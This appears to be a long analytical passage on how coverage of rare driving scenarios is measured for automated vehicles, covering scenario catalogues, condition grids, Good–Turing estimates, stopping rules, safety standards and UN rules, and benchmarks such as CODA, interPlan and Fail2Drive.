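*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) defines coverage as the degree to which scenarios observed in real data cover the ODD. It adopts two requirements from earlier work on testing robots, that the result should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of miles driven doesn't meet these requirements because it has no upper limit, and the number of failures found doesn't because nobody knows how many exist.

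Researchers have tried measuring coverage against lists of scenario types, grids of conditions, distances in a model's feature space, and shares of probability or risk. A test set can have full coverage by one of these measures and almost none by another.

### A list of scenario types

The simplest way to measure coverage is to take a list of rare-event categories and calculate the share that the test set includes. Waymo's WOD-E2E has clips in all 11 of its own categories, so it covers 100% of its list, but it would also cover 100% with only one clip in each category.

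De Gelder and colleagues tried more demanding measures on highD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle. Software then searched the recordings for ten categories of scenario and found about 237,000 examples, including 2,992 cut-ins. It also gave each example tags for the types, positions and movements of the surrounding vehicles. With 18 tags and ten categories, there are 180 combinations. If testers want n examples of each,

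tag coverage = (sum over all combinations of min(n, examples found)) / (180 × n)

Taking the smaller of the two numbers prevents a common combination from making up for a rare one. Every combination had at least ten examples, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, it was about 97%, based on the published counts.

These figures do not measure how well a test set covers deer or fallen cargo. The only road users with tags are cars and trucks, so leaving out something untagged cannot lower the score.

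Another measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario in the catalogue. It was about 75%, and in the remaining moments no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list. Adding a "no vehicle ahead" category would raise the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a catalogue with only two entries, motorway driving and all other driving, would also reach 100%, although it would leave out nearly everything that matters. False detections also raise the score.

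They recommend using such measures to find gaps, but leave it to future work to determine how much coverage is enough. They also note that a vehicle has to cope with whatever conditions it meets, including any outside its ODD. For example, a car designed for dry roads may get caught in the rain.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) instead proposes a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours. Developers would label each stretch of a fleet's recordings with the behaviour it shows and the conditions at the time, then calculate coverage from the labels. This is also a plan for future work.

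A catalogue may also count a test under a scenario that the test no longer produces. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which the ego vehicle changes lane into a gap between two cars. One version of the software leaves too little distance, so the test reveals a fault. A more cautious version keeps the vehicle in its lane, so the test no longer includes a lane change, although the catalogue still lists it under "lane change".

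### A grid of conditions

A cut-in at noon on a dry road is a different problem from one at night in the rain, so testers may divide each scenario type by its conditions. Suppose they describe a cut-in by ten factors, such as the gap, the difference in speed, the light and the road surface, and allow five values for each. The number of combinations is

5^10 = 9,765,625

Running these one after another would take 18.6 years at one minute of simulation each. Adding an eleventh factor would raise that to 93 years.

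In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019), Amersbach and Winner accept that nobody can test every combination. They estimate how many scenarios would correspond to the test distance required for approval based on mileage alone, and how many a developer could feasibly simulate. The feasible number is about a tenth of the required number.

Software engineers often reduce such grids by pairwise testing, choosing tests so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. One test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and known designs use fewer than 50.

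A smaller example shows how this works. With three factors of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

| Test | Road | Light | Vehicle cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Motorcycle |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Motorcycle |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Car |

None of the four tests includes a motorcycle cutting in on a wet road at night. If the software confuses a single headlight with its reflection only in that combination, it will pass all four.

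In the larger grid, fifty tests can contain at most 6,000 of the 15,000 possible combinations of three values (40%), and at most 1.6% of the combinations of five. Pairwise testing is a sensible way to find faults that depend on one or two conditions, but corner cases often depend on more, which is largely why they are rare.

Even the full grid contains only the factors that somebody chose. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The sign, the pole and the person are all ordinary, and a grid would separate the two scenes only if it included whether the pole is fixed as a factor.

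The grid also gives every combination the same weight, whether drivers meet it every morning or once in a lifetime. Some combinations, such as snow falling in a tunnel, are impossible.

### Distance in a feature space

A neural network can learn the factors instead. It turns each recording into a list of numbers called features, much like the embeddings Mobileye uses to search for similar clips. Testers can then count a new event as covered if its features are close enough to those of an event in the test set.

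Koopman illustrates this with a drawing of two clusters of training data, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A damp road lies between the clusters, and a frozen or flooded road lies far from both. A distance measure could identify both kinds of road as gaps without anyone naming them beforehand.

But the two stop-sign scenes might be very close together in such a space, even though they require different driving. Closeness is useful only if the network has learned the differences that matter for safety. The distances between recordings also don't give a percentage of coverage by themselves, because testers can't measure how much of the space real traffic occupies.

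One approach is to divide the space of scenarios into types and count the types. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues trained a network on 9,841 three-second scenarios from the highD dataset. The network compresses the movements of up to nine vehicles into 64 numbers and assigns the scenario to the nearest of a set of learned examples, each representing a type.

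Roßberg and colleagues trained versions of the network with 64, 128 and 256 scenario types, though the last used only 253. With more types, the scenarios within each became more alike, and the error in reconstructing unfamiliar scenarios from their type fell from 4.40 to 2.70. However, the network became no better at predicting whether a vehicle would change lane. They conclude that there is still no reliable way to choose the number of types, and that choice affects every estimate of what is missing.

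### Estimating the probability of something new

Coverage is more meaningful when measured as a share of probability than as a share of types, because common events then count for more than rare ones. A catalogue covers 99% of the probability if its types account for 99% of the events a vehicle will meet. This share is hard to measure because the missing 1% consists of types nobody has recorded.

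The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate this share, which Good published in 1953. Let N be the number of recorded events and N1 the number that are the only one of their type. Then

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N1 / N

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 events, of which 120 are the only one of their type. An event picked at random has a 12% chance of being one of those 120, in which case its type would not appear among the other 999. The next event from the same source should have about the same chance of being a new type.

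A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many types are missing. If N2 types occurred exactly twice, the number of unseen types is at least about

N1² / (2 × N2)

If 120 event types occurred once and 40 occurred twice, the lower estimate is 180 unseen types. There could be many more, because no sample can rule out a huge number of extremely rare types.

Both results depend on how finely the team divides events into types. A mattress, a ladder and a sofa in the lane may be three types with one event each, or one type called "large object in the lane". If the team merges types until only ten types contain a single event, the chance of a new type falls from 12% to 1%, even though the recordings and the car are unchanged.

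When testers sort events into types, they should probably put two events in the same type if a system that handles one will also handle the other. They can check this by trying the system on many variations of an event, but the result may change with the next version of the software.

Once the types are settled, the estimate can distinguish between two worlds that Koopman imagines, in each of which a vehicle meets about a thousand unsafe surprises in a billion miles. If there are 100 types of surprise, each turns up about ten times, so almost certainly no type will occur only once and the estimate will be close to 0%. If there are 100,000 types, about 990 of the thousand surprises will be the only one of their type, and the estimate will be 99%. Developers could therefore use their own records to find out which world theirs resembles more.

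The formula assumes that the events are independent draws from ordinary driving, but recordings from a fleet often aren't. If a second passing car also recorded 60 of the 120 single events, N1 would fall to 60 and N would rise to 1,060. The estimate would drop to 5.7%, although the fleet had recorded no new events. Testers can avoid this by counting each incident once.

Mining clips biases the estimate, which is a more serious problem. A search for construction sites returns many similar clips, which lowers the estimate, while a search for anything odd collects events that appear only once, which raises it. Either way, the estimate gives the chance that the next clip *from that search* will be new. To estimate what a car will meet on the road, developers need a random sample of driving in which someone has labelled every relevant event. Corner-case datasets omit most of such a sample by design.

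### A rule for when to stop collecting

Hauer and colleagues ask how much driving data developers need before they can call a list of scenario types complete. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, which is like working out how many cards someone must buy at random to get a full set.

The method starts with the frequency of each known type. It then adds an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability and reduces the other probabilities slightly so that they still add up to 1. A computer draws events at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of events that was enough in, for example, 95% of the repetitions. If developers have collected more events than that without finding a new type, they can stop collecting.

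Hauer and colleagues applied this to four catalogues, three invented and one derived from American driving data. For an invented motorway catalogue with 45 types and 50,000 events, they calculate that 46,561 events are enough to be 99% confident that no type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more is missing, so the catalogue meets that standard. To have the same confidence for types as rare as 1 in 100,000, they would need 512,982 events, about ten times as many as the catalogue contains.

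Roßberg and colleagues used the same method with their learned types. These are the numbers of events needed at 95% confidence:

| Catalogue | Known types | New type at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues, motorway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer and colleagues, city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
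| Roßberg and colleagues | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Many of these numbers are close to 3,000, 30,000 or 300,000, the values the rule of three gives for a single missing type. The simulation adds little to that rule when the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones. When some known types are even rarer than the imaginary one, the number rises because the simulation must run until those appear too.

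Hauer and colleagues found that the number of known types made no difference, and Roßberg and colleagues write that their own results contradict this. The two studies disagree less than that suggests. Hauer and colleagues' city catalogue, which includes fifteen very rare types, shows the same rise that Roßberg and colleagues found, and both groups explain it the same way. In the last column, the number of types makes no clear difference in either study.

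Roßberg and colleagues trained their network on 9,841 scenarios. At the level of 1 in 1,000, that is more than enough if the network divides them into 64 types, but only about a third of what is needed with 128. Whether the recordings are complete therefore depends on how finely the network divides them. The frequencies are also unnatural, because they balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping each made up about a third.

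For the long tail, the number of events required soon becomes impractical. If each mile counts as one event, a type of falling cargo that appears once in 50 million miles would take 150 million miles to find with 95% confidence. Even then, the method doesn't determine how many variations of each type to test.

Missing kinds of surprise can also be common in total even when each one is known to be rare. In Koopman's world of 100,000 kinds, each kind makes up 1 in 100,000 surprises. After 50,000 surprises, no kind as common as 1 in 10,000 would be missing, but the kinds not yet seen would still account for about 61% of future surprises. Someone who knew only the first fact could think the work was almost done. Under Hauer and colleagues' rule, the developers could not stop yet, because new kinds would keep appearing, and the Good–Turing estimate would show that most surprises were still of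 unseen kinds.

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge the other assumptions. The samples must be independent, and someone must choose the probability of the imaginary type. The data must also come from where the system will drive, since more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

### From probability to risk

A small share of probability can be a large share of risk. Section one's formula multiplies the frequency of an event, f, by the chance q that the system handles it badly and the harm s that follows. Using it here gives

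risk coverage = (sum of f × q × s over tested types) / (sum of f × q × s over all types)

Suppose unseen types make up 1% of events but are, on average, 20 times as risky per event as the others. Their share of the risk is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.99), or about 17%, so a test set that covers 99% of the probability would cover only about 83% of the risk.

This denominator matters most for safety and is the hardest to calculate. Developers can estimate f for known types from a large fleet. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, a paper from Mercedes-Benz, describes a method under development for this, in which production cars would reduce their recordings to abstract descriptions and send them wirelessly. But nobody can measure q or s for an unidentified type. *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a way to estimate the performance of safety-related components,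 reports that existing risk methods still handle long-tail scenarios, unknown scenarios and changing operating conditions poorly.

### Can anyone list the whole tail?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the long tail as huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". If their agent, Meteor, can keep identifying new kinds of failure, the list should eventually include most of the ones that matter.

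Part of the claim, that every reproducible error can go on a list, is true by definition, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name. It is unclear how much of the risk comes from failures that the agent cannot name, or that never occur in the data it searches. The training objective reduces the loss in the worst scenario on the list, so it offers no protection against a scenario that is not on it.

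Koopman's argument concerns how quickly repairs reduce the rate of surprises. To halve that rate in the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, developers would have to drive about 69 billion miles and fix the system's handling of every kind they met. That is nearly 350 times the distance Waymo had reported by August 2026.

The real tail is probably not so uniform. Suppose instead that half of all surprises come from 100 kinds and the other half from 100,000 kinds. During the first billion miles, developers find and fix almost all of the 100 kinds, and the average distance between surprises doubles from 1 million to 2 million miles. During the second billion, it rises only to about 2.02 million. Extrapolating from the early results could therefore mislead, because progress almost stops once the common problems are fixed.

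Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling, and warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that it could make acceptable safety impossible to reach by a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Vehicles would also have to recognise when they face a surprise and stay safe while uncertain.

In this arithmetic, repairs lower the rate, however slowly. Koopman doubts they will lower it enough, for two further reasons. The world keeps changing, so new kinds of surprise replace some of the old ones. Retraining also doesn't always work, so cars may keep failing in ways that are already on the list.

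*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the problem to combinations of factors. A space with many dimensions has exponentially many corners, and fixing a failure in one corner does not fix failures in the others. Thirty factors with two extreme values each produce more than a billion corners. Breitenstein and colleagues, who compiled a catalogue of corner cases, also write that the number of examples is infinite.

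Infinitely many examples can still fall into a finite list of types, though. The list doesn't need a separate entry for each shape of fallen cargo if the vehicle reliably avoids any solid object in its lane. Mobileye's case is strongest where many different events have the same safe response, and weaker where a small detail changes the response, as with the stop sign.

Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of the road. Koopman slowed down because something seemed wrong, then realised the dog was straining against a leash too thin to see. A car driving between the two would have caught the leash. Probably nobody would have put this scene in a catalogue beforehand. A driver who slows down for anything odd doesn't need the scene to be listed, but an automated system first has to recognise that it is odd, which Koopman considers a largely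 unsolved problem.

Developers could test whether the tail is enumerable by freezing a catalogue on a certain date and collecting every failure from a random sample of later driving. People who did not write the catalogue would then decide which failures fit an existing entry. If almost all did, and fixing the failure described in an entry also fixed the new examples of it, Mobileye's view would gain strong support. A steady supply of failures that fit no entry would support Koopman's view. *Driving The Long Tail* shows examples of what Meteor finds, including an aeroplane on a road, but gives no such count. Koopman's numbers are invented, so neither side has yet shown how heavy the real tail is.

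### What standards and regulations require

The standards ISO 21448 and UL 4600, along with the new United Nations rules on automated driving, deal most directly with this question. None of them requires a test set to cover a specific percentage of the long tail.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no broken parts but is not good enough for its task, such as a working camera whose software overlooks a grey box. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), real driving data are considered essential for checking it. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazards. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* explains that part of the work is to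 identify triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness, and to test the system in scenarios. The developer sets the targets for the remaining risk and has to justify them.

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes for developers to consider but sets no pass mark for road performance. A developer who relies on a scenario catalogue therefore has to argue that the catalogue is good enough.

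The newer United Nations rules date from June 2026, when the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts for two groups of countries, one of which is a draft regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified these members of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

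The other text is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member decides how to bring the regulation into national law. The draft it published includes requirements for the manufacturer's safety management and testing, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale.

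A UN session report from March 2026, reproduced by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, explains that both drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the global regulation sets no single performance figure. The general standard is a competent and careful human driver. Under a proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard, and no method would count as better than another.

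The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles bases its assessment heavily on the traffic scenarios relevant to each use of the vehicle, so it defines those uses first. This makes approvals easier to compare, but again raises the question of whether the list of scenarios is complete.

There are good reasons not to set a numerical threshold. A manufacturer could meet a 95% target by merging scenario types, and a target for one kind of road might make no sense for another. But without a number, much depends on the assessors' judgement. A further proposal for the UN rules, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors name scenarios missing from a manufacturer's tests and request evidence on them. They could also vary the starting conditions and test at or beyond the boundaries of the ODD.

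This would give manufacturers a reason to look beyond the cases their systems already handle. But the assessors, too, can request only what they think of, and types of case that nobody has thought of will be found only by monitoring vehicles already on the road. The UN's draft guidance on interpreting the rules is still under discussion, and a vote is expected in March 2027.

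## Does higher average accuracy mean better performance on corner cases?

Average accuracy can't show whether a system that does better in ordinary driving also does better on rare events, because rare scenes hardly affect the average. If the two did improve together, developers could improve performance on rare events by working on the average score. This would be useful because nobody has managed to list every rare event.

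Suppose that 0.03% of scenes are rare, and that a system succeeds in 99.9% of ordinary scenes and 50% of rare ones. Its overall success rate is

0.9997 × 99.9% + 0.0003 × 50% = 99.885%

Changes to the system would affect this figure as follows:

| Version | Ordinary scenes | Rare scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 50% | 99.885% |
| Better in rare scenes | 99.9% | 90% | 99.897% |
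| Better in ordinary scenes | 99.95% | 50% | 99.935% |
| Better in ordinary scenes, fails all rare ones | 99.95% | 0% | 99.920% |

Raising success in rare scenes from 50% to 90% adds 0.012 percentage points to average accuracy, while raising it in ordinary scenes from 99.9% to 99.95% adds 0.05 points, about four times as much. A version that halves the failures in ordinary scenes but fails in every rare scene therefore has a higher average than one that handles 90% of rare scenes with ordinary scenes unchanged.

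A gain of 0.012 points is also hard to detect. Testers would need about 580,000 random scenes per version to distinguish it from chance, but a separate test with 30 rare scenes per version would probably reveal the improvement. Rare scenes account for only 13% of the original version's failures, but if each of those failures does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one, they cause 88% of the harm.

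This arithmetic shows only that the two scores can move apart. A better design or more training data might still improve both.

### Six detectors in reverse order

CODA allows a direct comparison, because Li and colleagues report how each detector did on ordinary images as well as on corner cases. For ordinary images they give average precision (AP), calculated here over boxes instead of pixels, and average recall (AR). These are the results for the six complete detectors trained on Waymo's recordings:

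| Detector | AP, ordinary images | AR, ordinary images | AR, CODA | AR, CODA, ten boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN with Swin | 44.2% | 49.0% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.6% | 48.1% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.9% | 47.0% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Deformable DETR | 40.4% | 49.8% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| RetinaNet | 39.7% | 47.7% | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 38.8% | 49.8% | 10.1% | 4.7% |

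The detectors' ranking by recall on CODA is the exact reverse of their ranking by AP. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 720, which seems to suggest that improving accuracy in ordinary traffic reduces performance on corner cases.

But AP penalises false alarms and CODA's recall does not, so a detector that draws many extra boxes gets a lower AP and a higher recall. We can check how much this matters by using recall for both scores, or by allowing only ten boxes per image. The next table gives rank correlations for all three training datasets, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With only six detectors, any value between about −0.89 and 0.89 could easily be due to chance.

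| Training data | AP and recall on CODA | Ordinary recall and recall on CODA | AP and recall on CODA, ten boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA10M | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| BDD100K | 0.37 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| Waymo | −1.00 | 0.26 | −0.14 |

The perfect reversal in ranking appears in only one of the nine comparisons, and it disappears when both scores measure recall. Sparse R-CNN's lead over Cascade R-CNN with Swin shrinks from 4.7 points to 0.3 when each detector is limited to ten boxes. For detectors trained on SODA10M, the ranking with ten boxes is nearly the same as the ranking by AP.

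Waymo's labels also complicate the comparison because they cover only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A detector that has learned to ignore everything else will have a higher AP on Waymo's images and a lower recall on CODA. This can't fully explain the results, because Cascade R-CNN with Swin also found fewer of CODA's common objects than Sparse R-CNN did (21.8% compared with 29.5%), although that comparison includes fewer than 600 objects.

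CODA shows that AP on ordinary images is an unreliable guide for choosing between detector designs, because which design does better on corner cases depends on the scoring rule. It gives no good evidence that more accurate detectors do worse on corner cases.

### Choosing scenes by one model's failures

The way testers select corner cases can also make a model's performance seem to fall more than it does. CODA's filter, for instance, kept common objects only if one existing detector had missed them. The part of CODA built with this filter is harder than the rest. A RetinaNet trained on BDD100K has an average recall of 10.2% on that part and 12.8% on CODA as a whole, which implies about 20% on the 443 scenes that people chose without the filter.

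The deletion of recognised objects probably doesn't explain the difference, although Li and colleagues attribute it to the filter. The deletion applied only to common classes, and the same RetinaNet found slightly more of the common objects in the filtered part (30.1%) than in the whole dataset (27.5%). This was also true of 16 of the 19 detectors with a score for common classes. The added difficulty comes from the unusual objects. Their size is one likely cause, since the scenes from KITTI contain no small corner cases.

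In other test sets, selecting by failure could matter much more. Suppose that two equally good models, A and B, each drive through 1,000 scenes. In 100 hard scenes, each model fails half the time. In the other 900, each fails 50 times. Both therefore succeed in 90% of all scenes. The testers now collect the 100 scenes in which A failed, 50 of them hard and 50 easy, and call them corner cases. If luck decides which scenes each model fails within the two groups, B will fail in about 25 of the hard scenes and 3 of the easy ones:

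| Test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scenes | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 hard scenes | 50% | 50% |
| The 100 scenes in which A failed | 0% | 72% |

A's performance falls by 90 points on the selected set, when the true fall is 40, while B's falls by only 18. This makes B look far better, although the models are equal.

The same bias can affect a model that resembles the one used for selection. CODA's filter used a version of Cascade R-CNN, so other detectors of that type might be at a disadvantage. The evidence is mixed. On common classes, Cascade R-CNN came last among the detectors trained on Waymo, but Cascade R-CNN with Swin came first among those trained on BDD100K. Testers can avoid most of the problem by using several models' failures to select scenes, then scoring every model on fresh recordings or variations of the same events.

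### Planners on ordinary and altered scenes

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, found a different problem with selecting scenarios because a planner fails on them. They searched Val14, a widely used set of ordinary nuPlan scenarios, and found 51 in which the leading planner, PDM-Closed, scored below 60%. Twenty of these failures came from simulation errors, such as a car starting off the road. In another 8, other vehicles behaved unrealistically, for instance by running a red light. In 13, the planner made basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining 10 involved pedestrians (6) or merging traffic (4), and in these the other road users could not react properly to the ego vehicle.

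The interPlan test uses altered versions of real nuPlan scenes. The alterations add traffic cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars or people crossing at bus stops, or change the destination so that the ego vehicle has to change lanes. The test has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types. It is closed-loop, and a planner scores 0 if it causes a collision or remains stuck behind an obstacle. None of the planners had trained on the altered scenes.

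The last column averages the scores for the five types without a required lane change:

| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | Obstacles and pedestrians only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 30 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 | 13 |
| IDM with MOBIL | Rules | 75 | 31 | 17 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 10 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 18 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 0 |
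| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 23 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 0 |

Every planner does much worse on interPlan, but the planners rank in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.82. A high average score seems to predict a better result in these rare scenes.

However, much of the agreement comes from the lane-change scenarios. PDM-Closed by design cannot change lanes. It never reached the required lane, but it still scored 62 in each of the three lane-change types because it drove smoothly and hit nothing. In those scenarios, interPlan rewards much the same lane-following as Val14. Without the lane-change scenarios, the correlation falls to 0.43, which could easily be chance with eight planners.

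Results for individual scenario types show why a single average is a weak guide. PDM-Closed has a nearly perfect score on Val14 but failed at every accident site. With jaywalking pedestrians, it scored 48, while IDM, the simple rule it uses to follow a lane, scored 66. PDM-Closed compares possible speeds over only the next two seconds, and in two scenarios a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. PDM-Open, which ignores other vehicles, passed one of the overtaking scenarios only because it failed to follow a curve in the lane.

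Hallgarten and colleagues also had a language model choose the manoeuvre and PDM-Closed carry it out. The score rose from 42 to 53 with the smaller of two Llama models and to 48 with the larger, but fell to 40 with GPT-3.5. These language models are now several generations old. The test is still in use, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) used its interface to build InterPlan-LongTail, a further set of rare but recoverable situations.

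### Does accuracy fall along a line?

Research on image recognition can help interpret these results. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested many models on images like those in their training data and on images from a different source. Models with higher accuracy on the first set usually had higher accuracy on the second, and after rescaling, the results lay close to a straight line. Every model can be much less accurate on the second set even when the models' ranking stays roughly the same. Miller and colleagues also found a much weaker relation in some cases, including images of tissue from different hospitals.

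The overall interPlan results resemble such a line. CODA is a less suitable comparison because it changes the objects to be found as well as the images. A model can't stay on the line if the new test requires it to find things it was trained to ignore.

Fail2Drive, a set of paired CARLA routes by Gerstenecker and colleagues, comes closer to a controlled experiment because only one thing changes within each pair. For the four strongest learned planners, the rank correlation between performance on the familiar routes and on the changed ones was exactly 0. PlanT ranked first on the familiar routes and second on the changed ones, while TransFuser++ moved from third to first. Four planners are too few to rule out a linear relationship between the two sets of scores, but the result doesn't support one.

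Papers often report the size of the fall instead of the final score. *BLUE* gives the formula for Fail2Drive as

relative change = 100 × (changed score − familiar score) / familiar score

HiP-AD is the most robust of the four by this measure, since its success rate fell by 20%, compared with 32% for PlanT. But HiP-AD also started with the lowest success rate, and it succeeded on fewer changed routes than PlanT or TransFuser++. A developer could reduce the fall simply by making the planner worse in ordinary traffic.

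### Why ordinary data may teach little about rare events

Whether corner-case performance improves along with average accuracy may depend on how a developer raises the average. A common method is to train on more recordings, most of which show ordinary driving. Liu and Feng's theorem, mentioned in the first section, gives one reason this may do little to improve performance on rare events.

During training, each example suggests a small correction to every parameter of the model. Software averages the corrections over many examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Let Y be the correction that one example suggests for one parameter, and let p be the share of examples that are safety-critical. Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the average correction from n examples:

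estimate from all examples = (1/n) × (sum of Y over all examples)

estimate from critical examples = (1/n) × (sum of Y over critical examples only)

They first assume that the corrections from ordinary examples average zero. Both estimates then have the same mean, μ, so leaving out the ordinary examples introduces no bias. They also assume that squared corrections are as large, on average, for critical examples as for all examples. Under both assumptions,

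n × variance(critical examples) = p × E[Y²] − μ² ≤ p × (E[Y²] − μ²) = p × n × variance(all examples)

The inequality holds because μ² is at least as large as p × μ². It follows that

variance(all examples) ≥ (1/p) × variance(critical examples)

If one example in a million is critical, ordinary data make the variance of the estimate at least a million times as large. For an event with probability p, Liu and Feng write this factor of 1/p as 10^r, where r is the event's "rarity", and say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity. Because r is a logarithm, this means only that the factor is inversely proportional to the event's probability.

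As a toy example, suppose that every critical example contributes a correction of +1, while each ordinary example contributes +1 or −1 at random. If one example in 1,000 is critical, a set of 10,000 contains about ten critical examples, which add up to +10. The sum of the ordinary examples is zero on average but typically misses zero by about 100, which is enough to hide the +10. If only the critical examples are used, the sum typically varies by about 3 from one set to another, and the variance is about 1,000 times smaller.

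Both assumptions are questionable for a model that is learning to drive. It learns from ordinary pedestrians what a pedestrian looks like and how fast one walks, which should also help when someone runs into the road. If ordinary examples contain useful corrections, the average correction isn't zero, and discarding those examples harms the model. Liu and Feng's own example is a different task, training simulated vehicles to cause crashes, in which moments without danger contain almost no information.

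Liu and Feng note that the assumption of equally large corrections is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. Once a model predicts ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should produce only small corrections. Liu and Feng regard both assumptions as simplifications that the effect does not strictly require. They also note that methods for rebalancing datasets can usually handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to 1.

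### A hundred times the data for an event ten times rarer

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain why ordinary driving might keep producing large corrections to the model. When a scene has more than one right answer, each recording pulls the model towards just one of them, even after the model has learned the correct proportion of each answer.

In their analysis, the signal for a rare event after T examples is proportional to p × T, because each occurrence pushes the model in the same direction. The noise from ordinary scenes grows only with the square root, as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the data. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

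p × √(T × d)

The model can learn the event reliably only when this ratio is large enough, which requires T to be at least about 1/(d × p²). So learning an event that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much data.

The toy example gives the same result. The sum of the critical corrections, n × p, equals the noise, √n, when n = 1/p². That takes a million examples for an event that makes up one example in 1,000, and 100 million for one that makes up one in 10,000. The developer also needs more recordings of the rarer event, about 10,000 instead of 1,000, because there is more ordinary driving to outweigh.

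If the developer trains only on the critical examples, the amount of driving they must search grows with 1/p instead of 1/p². The two differ by a factor of 1/p, the same factor as in Liu and Feng's theorem. Both arguments use the same arithmetic and have the same weakness, because both treat ordinary driving as pure noise for the rare event.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derived their result for a network with one hidden layer and data in which 90% of the examples are of one common kind with two equally correct labels. They conjecture that the problem is worse in deeper networks but give no measurements. In *Driving The Long Tail*, they list techniques that already reduce the noise, such as starting from a pretrained model, adding perception tasks and mining rare events. Their argument is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on more recordings of the same kind.

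### What the Chinchilla exponents are

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models to show that slow learning is normal. They say error falls as T^−α, where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1, so cutting error by a factor of 100 takes at least 10^20 times as much data.

The original paper gives larger exponents. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted

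loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and E is a floor that neither can lower. Exponents below 0.1 match an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), which found about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data using a formula without a floor. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua may have confused the two.

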